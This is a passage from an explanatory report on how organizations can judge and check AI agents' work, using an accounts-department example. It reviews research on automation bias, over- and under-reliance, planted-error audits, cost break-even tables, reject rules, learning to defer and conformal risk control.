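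Training can also improve an agent's forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for stating confidence that matched the outcome of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but much of the drop came from the agent learning that it usually failed. The agent also became better at recognizing from the start which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A similar agent in another simulation did improve at this early in its runs.

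An agent like this could warn the accounts department that it would probably fail to resolve a certain dispute. An assessor trained on task demands can make the same kind of forecast. But if the agent succeeds on some attempts at the dispute and fails on others, neither forecast would show whether a particular attempt had failed.

### What an agent's confidence can be used for

An agent's confidence is probably most useful for deciding which cases to check first. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 invoices wrong and a clerk has time to check 50. Checking 50 at random would catch 10 errors on average. Checking the 50 with the lowest confidence would catch about 11 errors at a discrimination of 0.54 and about 16 at 0.75, the lowest and highest values in Princeton's tracker. These estimates assume that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for successes and failures. Even at 0.75, the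 agent would have gotten about 4 of the 50 unchecked invoices wrong, so high confidence alone isn't a good enough reason to pay a supplier.

The department also shouldn't read a stated 90 percent as a 90 percent chance of success. It could correct the percentages by comparing past ratings with results on its own invoices. This can make them accurate on average, but it normally leaves the cases in the same order, so it doesn't help the clerk find more errors.

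An agent can also have low confidence because the request is unclear, which a person can often fix quickly. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate separately how confident they were in their next action and how much information was missing from the request. If too much was missing, the agent asked the user a question. On household tasks, half of them deliberately vague, this method scored 73 percent higher than a single confidence rating on a measure that combined how many vague requests the agent caught with how often its questions were justified. If a supplier writes that "the last delivery" was short in a week with three deliveries, the agent could ask which one before it tries to settle the dispute.

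## How people misjudge and over-rely on automated help

People can misjudge an agent before it does a task, as when a manager expects it to succeed where it will fail, or afterwards, as when a clerk doesn't notice that it failed. More informative test results could correct the manager's expectations. They wouldn't help a clerk who approves a bad settlement without opening the contract, because the clerk already has the information needed to reject it.

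### Guessing where an AI system will succeed

Nobody can try an AI system on every task, so people generalize from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these generalizations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks.

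For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When it did, it could easily mislead them. People who saw Llama-2-70B solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. The model also kept track of soccer players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed at a nearly identical one.

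A better model can therefore have a lower success rate on the tasks people give it. Suppose an old agent can only read invoices, so the accounts department gives it 100 invoices, and it reads them all correctly. A new agent reads invoices equally well and can also settle disputes about contract terms, but not about quantities. The manager sees it settle a contract dispute, assumes it can settle quantity disputes too, and gives it 20 contract disputes and 30 quantity disputes along with the 100 invoices. The new agent gets 120 of its 150 tasks right, or 80 percent.

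To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight models:

score = (Σ b over right answers + α Σ (1 − b) over wrong answers) / (number right + α × number wrong)

Here b is the chance of success that a person would expect after seeing one other answer, as predicted by a small language model trained on the survey. The weight α is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. A user with α = 1 relies on the model when success seems at least 50 percent likely, and a user with α = 99 relies on it only when success seems at least 99 percent likely.

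| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models, but the evidence is fairly weak. Scores at the 99 percent threshold differ by at most 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The formula also divides by each model's number of wrong answers, so making fewer of them barely improves GPT-4's score.

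The scores are better evidence that people can't foresee the failures of any of these models. At α = 99, nearly all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, and people would have given each of the eight models roughly a 60 percent chance of answering them correctly.

People may not learn all they can from using a system repeatedly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do three tasks with the same simulated assistant. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time when checking grammar, 60 percent when planning travel and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

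Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each result should change that estimate:

change = (result − current estimate) / (n + t)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n measures how firmly the person held the original belief. If someone starts at 70 percent and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen four answers, one wrong answer should lower their estimate by 14 points to 56 percent. On average, participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as the rule required, which would leave this person at 63 percent.

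People also carried their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because the assistant was the same in both tasks, and AI models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. But a clerk who has watched an agent read invoices well for a month will probably expect too much of it when it first handles a dispute.

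These beliefs affected what people delegated. The researchers estimated that someone who thought the assistant was 90 percent accurate had about twice the odds of letting it answer as someone who thought it was 50 percent accurate. Participants learned the correct answer after every round, but an accounts department may never find out that a settlement was bad.

In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people also responded weakly to evidence. After watching the tool make ten attempts, they bid for the chance to use it, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. At the success rates they had seen, the chance would be worth 45 cents to the first group and 25 cents to the second. The first group therefore undervalued the tool far more, although some people may have bid low because they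 doubted their own ability to instruct it.

### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied over-reliance in aircraft cockpits long before AI agents existed. In a 1997 article, *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (relying on it too little).

Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it seems reliable. Automation bias means accepting the system's output instead of examining the evidence oneself, which can lead to errors of omission or commission. A clerk who overlooks a duplicate invoice that the agent didn't flag makes an omission error. Paying an invoice because the agent approved it, even though the record on the screen shows that the company has already paid it, is a commission error.

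In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulator, an experiment described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half had only the instruments. The other half also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and was usually but not always right. Students with the computer responded to 59 percent of the events it failed to report, while students with only the instruments responded to 97 percent.

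*Automation*, a report from the same research program, found, however, that people with an aid did modestly better on all the events where it worked properly. An aid can therefore improve average performance while making people less likely to catch its failures.

A person who follows wrong advice may not have looked at the evidence, may have looked and explained it away, or may have looked without taking it in. People can't always say afterwards which of these happened. In a study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some remembered seeing signals that would have confirmed the automation's report, although those signals had never appeared. If an accounts manager asks a clerk whether they checked the delivery record, the clerk may answer honestly but be wrong.

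Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and explained both problems as effects of limited attention. Complacency appears mainly when other work competes for people's attention, as it does for most clerks. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't cure it.

### The experiment with 758 consultants

Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who named the jagged frontier, tested people using generative AI on realistic work. The 758 participants were about 7 percent of Boston Consulting Group's individual-contributor consultants, and good performance could affect their bonuses.

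All the consultants first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, in 18 steps that included market analysis and a press release. Earlier tests had shown that GPT-4 could do this well.

The others had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the interview notes held details that changed the answer.

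| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoe task: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe task: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task: coherence of the advice, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe task, AI made the work better and faster, and the weaker half of the consultants gained the most. On the brand task, consultants with AI were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than those without it. The trained group did worst, though its difference from the untrained group wasn't quite significant at the usual 5 percent level.

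The graders who rated coherence didn't know which brand was the right answer. They found the AI users' advice more coherent and persuasive than the other consultants', even among wrong recommendations. A manager who judges a dispute settlement by how well the agent argues for it could be misled in the same way.

The 19-point drop shows what can happen when skilled people with a financial reason to be right use AI on a task beyond its ability and get no warning. It isn't an estimate of how much harm AI does in consulting, because the researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would fail. It also comes from the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, and current models may well solve the brand task.

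### Trials with planted errors

Researchers can measure over-reliance more directly by planting errors in the advice. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
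| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared these results with those for correct suggestions, which presumably helped, so the harm compared with having no suggestion would be smaller.

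*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI critically, and they could choose whether to look at the AI's advice. Half had access to unmodified recommendations from GPT-4o, and half to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The errors lowered the average diagnostic reasoning score by 14 points after statistical adjustment.

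If the doctors did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the drop on the other three must have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

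A person may also agree with a wrong suggestion without having been misled by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9 percent of cases, compared with 40.4 percent for doctors who didn't see it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and most of the errors that looked like over-reliance would have occurred anyway. An accounts department that counts how often clerks approve an agent's mistakes should therefore also find out how often clerks make the same mistakes on their own.

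Other evidence mostly supports the finding that wrong advice does harm. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, includes 13 studies that analyzed right and wrong advice separately. In these studies, wrong advice often lowered performance, but people followed it less often than right advice, and experts were harder to mislead.

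A trial with real patients found no sign that doctors copied from an AI system. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't, and a classifier couldn't reliably tell them apart. This is reassuring about wholesale copying but is weaker evidence about rare errors, because a doctor who accepted one bad suggestion in fifty would barely affect the comparison.

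### Under-reliance

People can also do worse by ignoring good advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) measured both this error and over-reliance in an art task done by non-experts and a professional dermatology task.

| What people did | Art | Dermatology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 31% | 10% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and it was wrong | 67% | 85% |
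| Change in accuracy caused by misleading advice | −17 points | −7 points |

The dermatology participants were harder to mislead, but they also rejected nine out of ten corrections that would have helped them. Whether this resistance helps overall depends on how often the AI is right.

Suppose people are right on 50 of 100 cases by themselves, and an AI system is right on 90 percent of both the cases they get right and the cases they get wrong. With the dermatology group's habits, they would gain 4.5 correct answers from the AI and lose about 0.7, ending up with 54. They would end up with 62 with the art group's habits, and the AI alone would get 90. If the AI were right on only 30 percent of both kinds of case, the dermatology group's habits would leave them with about 4 fewer correct answers than they would get by themselves, and the art group's habits with about 7 fewer.

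In the art task, people who did better when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was right, with a correlation of −0.42. Some apparent vigilance is probably general distrust. A clerk who rejects everything the agent proposes will never approve one of its errors, but the department will gain nothing from having the agent.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 50 US doctors, also found that access to a good system did little. Doctors with a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it captured only about an eighth of the possible gain. Some doctors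 may have distrusted the model or asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

This reluctance to use advice from software, even after being told that it is more accurate, is called algorithm aversion. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. But in a pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted those less on average than the correct ones. An organization can't safely assume that its staff lean one way, so it has to measure how often they accept bad output and reject good output.

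### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest attempt to combine this evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference in performance in standard deviations, and it is positive when the combination did better.

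| Comparison | Effect size |
| --- | --- |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, when choosing among given options | −0.27 |
| The same, when creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not significant) |

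On average, people did better with AI's help than without it, but using only the more accurate of the two would have worked better still. The result depended heavily on whether people or AI were more accurate alone. In one set of experiments included in the analysis, AI alone identified fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people alone with 55 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. When the task was to classify birds, AI alone again reached 73 percent, but people alone reached 81 percent and the two together reached 90 percent.

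Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the accounts department, a clerk who succeeds on 95 percent of disputes could probably improve the work of an agent that succeeds on 70 percent. If a later agent outperforms the clerk, the clerk's corrections may make its work worse. The department might still want a clerk to review the settlements, perhaps because a law requires it, but shouldn't expect the review to raise accuracy.

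The average is a poor guide to any one arrangement, because results varied greatly between experiments. In over 95 percent of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, whereas an agent does the work itself and passes only some cases to a person. Only three experiments divided the parts of a task between people and AI in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

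Newer clinical research has found similar results. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

### Training and accountability

Training in how to use AI may not reduce over-reliance. On the brand task, the consultants trained to prompt GPT-4 were 24 points less likely to be correct than those without AI, compared with 14 points for untrained GPT-4 users. The doctors in Pakistan still lost 14 points after 20 hours of training that covered critical evaluation, though the study had no untrained group for comparison.

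Training about automation bias itself seems to work somewhat better. In a later flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that this training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. So clerks might learn to question an approval that contradicts the records but still overlook a duplicate that the agent didn't flag.

In the same experiment, crews of two missed as many unreported problems as people working alone, and followed wrong advice as often. A second reviewer doubles the cost of checking, so a company should test whether a second reviewer catches anything the first one misses before paying for one.

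Telling people they are accountable doesn't reliably work either. When Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

### Showing confidence or explanations

Displaying the AI's confidence is easy, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither this nor providing explanations had a significant effect on how well people and AI did together. Agents' stated confidence also often barely distinguishes their successes from their failures.

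The kind of explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The researchers left in any errors the model made.

| Advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed when the explanation was also wrong |
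| --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Doctors did best when they saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, but they followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as doctors who saw almost no explanation. Some of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it didn't. In cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

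Showing the AI's two most likely answers is another inexpensive option. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had gotten right. It rose by 5.3 points on questions the AI had gotten wrong, but that increase wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller parts, which people answered without seeing the model's answers. This reduced the risk of over-reliance, but on questions the AI had gotten right, people scored 25.1 points lower than when they were shown the two answers.

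### Requiring an independent answer first

If a clerk decides how to settle a dispute before seeing the agent's proposal, the proposal can't influence that first decision, though the clerk may still defer to it afterwards. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared people who saw the AI's advice immediately with people who had to decide first. The first group agreed with correct advice more often. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they agreed with wrong advice, possibly because there were too few such cases to detect a difference.

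Softer interventions ask people to stop and think before accepting a result. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several of these on AI-written drafts, some with planted errors. People generally judged the drafts with errors less accurately than those without. Only some of the differences in over-reliance between interventions were statistically significant.

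An organization may get more from independent human and AI answers by combining them than by letting one overrule the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because people and AI made different errors. If the people had seen the AI's answers first, they would probably have repeated some of its errors and lost part of that benefit.

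The drawback is that a clerk who independently matches every invoice saves no time by having an agent. Independently matching one invoice in 20 would take only 5 percent of the original work and would show how the agent's error rate compares with the clerk's. It would also help clerks keep the skills they need to check the rest. Medical Economics notes that doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance have already become less proficient at the procedure.

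### Planting errors in everyday work

Organizations can also plant errors outside experiments. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to keep screeners alert and see how many they catch. The accounts department could occasionally change the quantity on an invoice after the agent has matched it, and see whether the clerk notices.

Such tests let the department estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch, which training and confidence scores can't do. If reviewers catch about 80 percent, it takes around 60 planted errors to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points either way. A clerk who reviews 600 invoices a week, with an error planted in one of every 50, would see 60 in five weeks. Someone also has to invent realistic errors, keep a list of them, and remove any the clerk misses before the company pays a supplier the wrong amount.

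It is less certain that planted errors make people better at catching real ones. People react more strongly to seeing an automated aid fail than to seeing it work. But in another experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, people's performance dropped sharply when the AI's advice got worse and then only partly recovered, so experiencing bad advice didn't fully protect them.

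The measured catch rate may also be too high. People tend to miss rare errors more often than common ones, and a clerk who finds a planted error every day has a reason to keep looking. If the department stops planting errors, it can't assume that the clerk will keep catching 80 percent of the real ones. The department should also plant correct but unusual invoices, such as one for a genuine partial delivery, and count how many the clerk wrongly rejects. Otherwise a clerk could catch every planted error by rejecting every invoice.

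## Rules for delegating, checking or keeping a task

Once a department knows how often its agent makes mistakes and how many of them its reviewers catch, it can compare the cost of keeping a task with people, delegating it with a check and delegating it without one.

Suppose a clerk costs $30 to match an invoice to its order and gets 1 percent of matches wrong. An agent costs $2 and gets 5 percent wrong, and a person can review the agent's match for $8. An error that nobody detects costs the company $800. (The numbers are invented.) The expected cost of each arrangement is

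cost of the work + cost of checking + chance of an undetected error × cost of the error

| Arrangement | Work and checking | Undetected errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk alone | $30 | 1% × $800 = $8 | $38 |
| Agent, unchecked | $2 | 5% × $800 = $40 | $42 |
| Agent, with a reviewer who misses 30% of its errors | $10 | 5% × 30% × $800 = $12 | $22 |
| Agent, with a reviewer who misses 80% of its errors | $10 | 5% × 80% × $800 = $32 | $42 |

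The agent's work costs a fifteenth as much as the clerk's, but without a check the agent is the worse choice. With a good reviewer, the agent is by far the best choice. A reviewer who misses 80 percent of errors prevents $8 of losses per invoice but also costs $8, so the review saves the company nothing. The inexperienced radiologists in the planted-error trial performed about that poorly.

The table leaves out the cost of fixing the errors the reviewer catches. If a clerk redoes those matches at $38 each, the $22 rises to about $23.30. For every 1% of correct matches that the reviewer wrongly rejects, it rises by about another 36 cents.

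### Break-even points

The unchecked agent is cheaper than the clerk if its error rate is below 4.5 percent, because 2 + 800 × error rate is then below 38. If the agent's error rate is 5 percent, reviewers have to catch at least 30 percent of its errors for the checked agent to match the clerk's $38. If they catch only 25 percent, the checked agent costs less than the unchecked one, but the department would still do better to leave the work with the clerk.

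With a reviewer who catches 70 percent, the cheapest arrangement depends on the agent's error rate as follows:

| Agent's error rate | Cheapest arrangement |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1.4% | Delegate without checking |
| 1.4% to 11.7% | Delegate and check |
| Above 11.7% | Keep with the clerk |

If reviewers catch less than about 22 percent of errors, checking is never the cheapest option, however good the agent is. The catch rate may also fall as the agent improves, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

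The cost of an error matters as much as its frequency. With the original agent and the better reviewer, skipping the check is cheapest when an error would cost less than about $229, and giving the invoice to the clerk is cheapest when an error would cost more than $4,000. Above $4,000, the clerk's lower error rate (1 percent, against 1.5 percent for the checked agent) is worth the extra wages. The department could therefore use the same agent with different rules for small and large invoices.

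The $30 should be the value of what the clerk would otherwise be doing. If clerks are scarce and disputes are waiting, that may be more than their wages.

### Chow's reject rule

The agent's 5 percent error rate is an average over easy and hard invoices. Suppose the agent gets 1 percent wrong on 90 of every 100 invoices and 41 percent wrong on the other ten, which are part deliveries. If the clerk takes the part deliveries and the agent does the rest unchecked, the average cost per invoice is 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $38 = $12.80, well below the $22 for reviewing everything.

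In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) should decline to answer. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) explain his rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the classifier should abstain whenever its expected loss on a case exceeds the cost of abstaining. In the accounts department, abstaining costs $38, the full cost of having a clerk do the match, so the agent should abstain on any match with more than a 38/800 = 4.75 percent chance of being wrong. This threshold is slightly above the 4.5 percent break-even point because the department has already spent $2 on the agent.

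Some managers will be reluctant to put a price on errors. They could instead set a maximum error rate for the matches they accept, and accept as many as that allows. Or they could fix the share of the work the agent should finish and minimize the errors in it. Franc and colleagues prove that all three goals lead to the same kind of rule, in which managers rank cases by risk and accept those below a cutoff.

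The department needs to know only which side of the cutoff each invoice falls on, not its exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question where the penalty for abstaining is 0.2 times the penalty for a mistake. The classifier should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

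A confidence cutoff still needs the cases in roughly the right order, and agents' stated confidence often orders them badly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cutoff for each category. If the agent is overconfident about part deliveries, a stricter cutoff for them would help.

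Even with a perfect ranking, a strict target can require people to handle a lot of the work. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of cases to reject as

(error rate − target) / (1 − target)

To cut errors among accepted matches from 5 percent to 1 percent, the department must hold back at least 4 percent of invoices. An agent that fails at 30 percent of disputes would have to hand off at least 26 percent of them to meet a 5 percent error target. On one set of trivia-like questions, the models Kotte tested were wrong so often that meeting a 10 percent error target meant rejecting at least 78 percent of their answers. A manager can calculate this minimum before spending anything on confidence scores.

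### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the cost of abstaining as fixed, but a clerk isn't equally good at every invoice. Suppose an invoice is so smudged that the agent has a 60 percent chance of matching it correctly and a clerk has 62 percent. Chow's rule would send it to the clerk. But the expected loss is 0.40 × $800 = $320 if the department accepts the agent's match, and $30 + 0.38 × $800 = $334 if the clerk redoes it. (Asking the supplier for a clean copy beats both.)

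Researchers call the more general approach learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that if only accuracy counts, a system should hand a case to the expert exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the expert's time also counts, the expert must be more likely to be right by a large enough margin to justify that time.

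Training a model first, then estimating and comparing how confident it and the expert should be on each case, can go wrong. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the model can only separate categories with a straight line and the expert is perfect on the larger group. A model trained by itself is fitted to both groups at once and will probably do badly on both. If it learns during training which cases the expert will take, it can ignore the larger group and fit the smaller one well.

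Most accounts departments don't train their own models, so they can't have an agent specialize in this way. They can still learn from past cases which invoices to send to the agent and which to send to clerks. To do this, they need records of the clerks' decisions on the same kinds of invoices and the correct answers, as well as the agent's results.

### Conformal risk control

A department can also use past cases to choose a confidence cutoff with a mathematical guarantee, even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends an older technique, conformal prediction, to do this.

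Suppose the department has 499 past invoices with known correct matches, and the agent's match and confidence for each. For any cutoff, it can count how many wrong matches it would have accepted. It then uses the lowest cutoff for which, at that cutoff and every higher one,

(wrong matches accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With n = 499 and a target of 1 percent, the cutoff can let through at most four wrong matches. This guarantees at most a 1 percent chance that the next invoice is matched wrongly and accepted.

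The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the past invoices and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. If so, the next invoice is no more likely to be bad than any of the 500, and the extra 1 in the formula covers the possibility that it is. The same method works for losses measured in dollars, as long as they have an upper limit and a stricter cutoff never increases the loss on any case. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores can push the cutoff so high that the clerks have to handle nearly every invoice.

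The guarantee limits wrong acceptances to 1 percent of all invoices, so if the department accepts only a fifth of the agent's matches, 5 percent of the accepted ones could be wrong. The 1 percent is also an average over the samples of past invoices the department might have collected, as the theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states, so an unlucky sample can produce a cutoff that is too lax.

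The limit also doesn't apply to each kind of invoice separately. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states that coverage can't be guaranteed for each individual case without assumptions about how the data are distributed. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 1 percent limit on errors across all the fields an agent fills in can allow about 8 percent in the fields that decide where an action goes, such as the account to pay.

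Agents pose a further problem because their tasks have several steps. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phone apps, to limit how often the actions they carry out are harmful. But *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) treats it as an open question how separate checks at each stage can control the risk of the whole procedure. If reading, matching and payment each have a 1 percent risk limit, the total risk could be as high as 3 percent.

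The most serious weakness is the assumption that future cases will resemble past ones. When Kotte set cutoffs on one dataset and used them on another where the models' error rate exceeded the target, the accepted answers missed the target in 14 of 16 combinations. In an accounts department, past results may become a poorer guide when the department takes on new suppliers or the vendor updates the agent. A fraudster who learns what the agent accepts will also send more invoices of that kind, and these won't be exchangeable with past ones.

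### How much testing a rule needs

Every rule so far depends on an error rate that somebody has to measure. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

After n trials without an error, the department can be 95 percent confident that the agent's true error rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To show that this rate is below the 4.5 percent break-even point, the department needs about 3/0.045 = 67 trials without an error, or 66 by the exact formula. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the department needs about 100.

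An agent can easily fail this test and still be good enough. One with a true error rate of 2 percent, well under the limit, would get through 66 trials without an error only about a quarter of the time. A longer test can allow a few errors and give the same assurance:

| Errors allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 4.5% | Chance that an agent with a 2% error rate passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
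| 0 | 66 | 26% |
| 1 | 104 | 38% |
| 2 | 138 | 48% |
| 5 | 231 | 68% |

The department has to choose the length of the test beforehand. If it restarts the test after every failure, even a bad agent will eventually complete a run without failing.

The trials also have to be independent and typical of the work. Running the same invoice 67 times is not equivalent to running 67 different invoices, and results on 67 tidy invoices from one supplier are weak evidence of how the agent will handle invoices from other suppliers. If the department wants the same assurance for part deliveries as for ordinary invoices, it needs 67 trials of each.

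The test result also depends on how many of the agent's errors the marker notices. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three for samples above 30, but also advises readers to ask how thorough the search for harm was. If the person marking the test misses 30 percent of the agent's errors, the department needs about 96 trials in which that person finds no errors.

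### When clerks decide whether to check

The calculations assume that someone carries out the review. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate to an AI system and how carefully to check the results. The worker puts in the effort and gets some of the benefit of success, while the organization bears most of the harm from failure.

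If a worker delegates with probability d and checks with effort s, the chance of success is

(1 − d) p_w + d p_a + d (1 − p_a) φ(s) p_w

Here p_w and p_a are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and φ(s) is the chance that the worker spots an AI error. The three terms cover the worker succeeding alone, the AI succeeding, and the worker catching the AI's error and redoing the task correctly.

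For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in d, the share of work delegated. The best choice is therefore nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, and workers fall into three groups: those who do the work themselves, those who delegate and check, and those who delegate without checking. A tiny difference in ability can move a worker from one group to another.

In the paper's worked example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so delegating without checking lowers the worker's average payoff by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units but saves the effort of doing the task. A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's errors therefore does the task by hand if it takes 1.3 units of effort, but delegates it unchecked if it takes 1.5. That switch reduces the value of the worker's output to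 the organization from about 7.1 to 4.9, below the example's minimum standard of 6.4.

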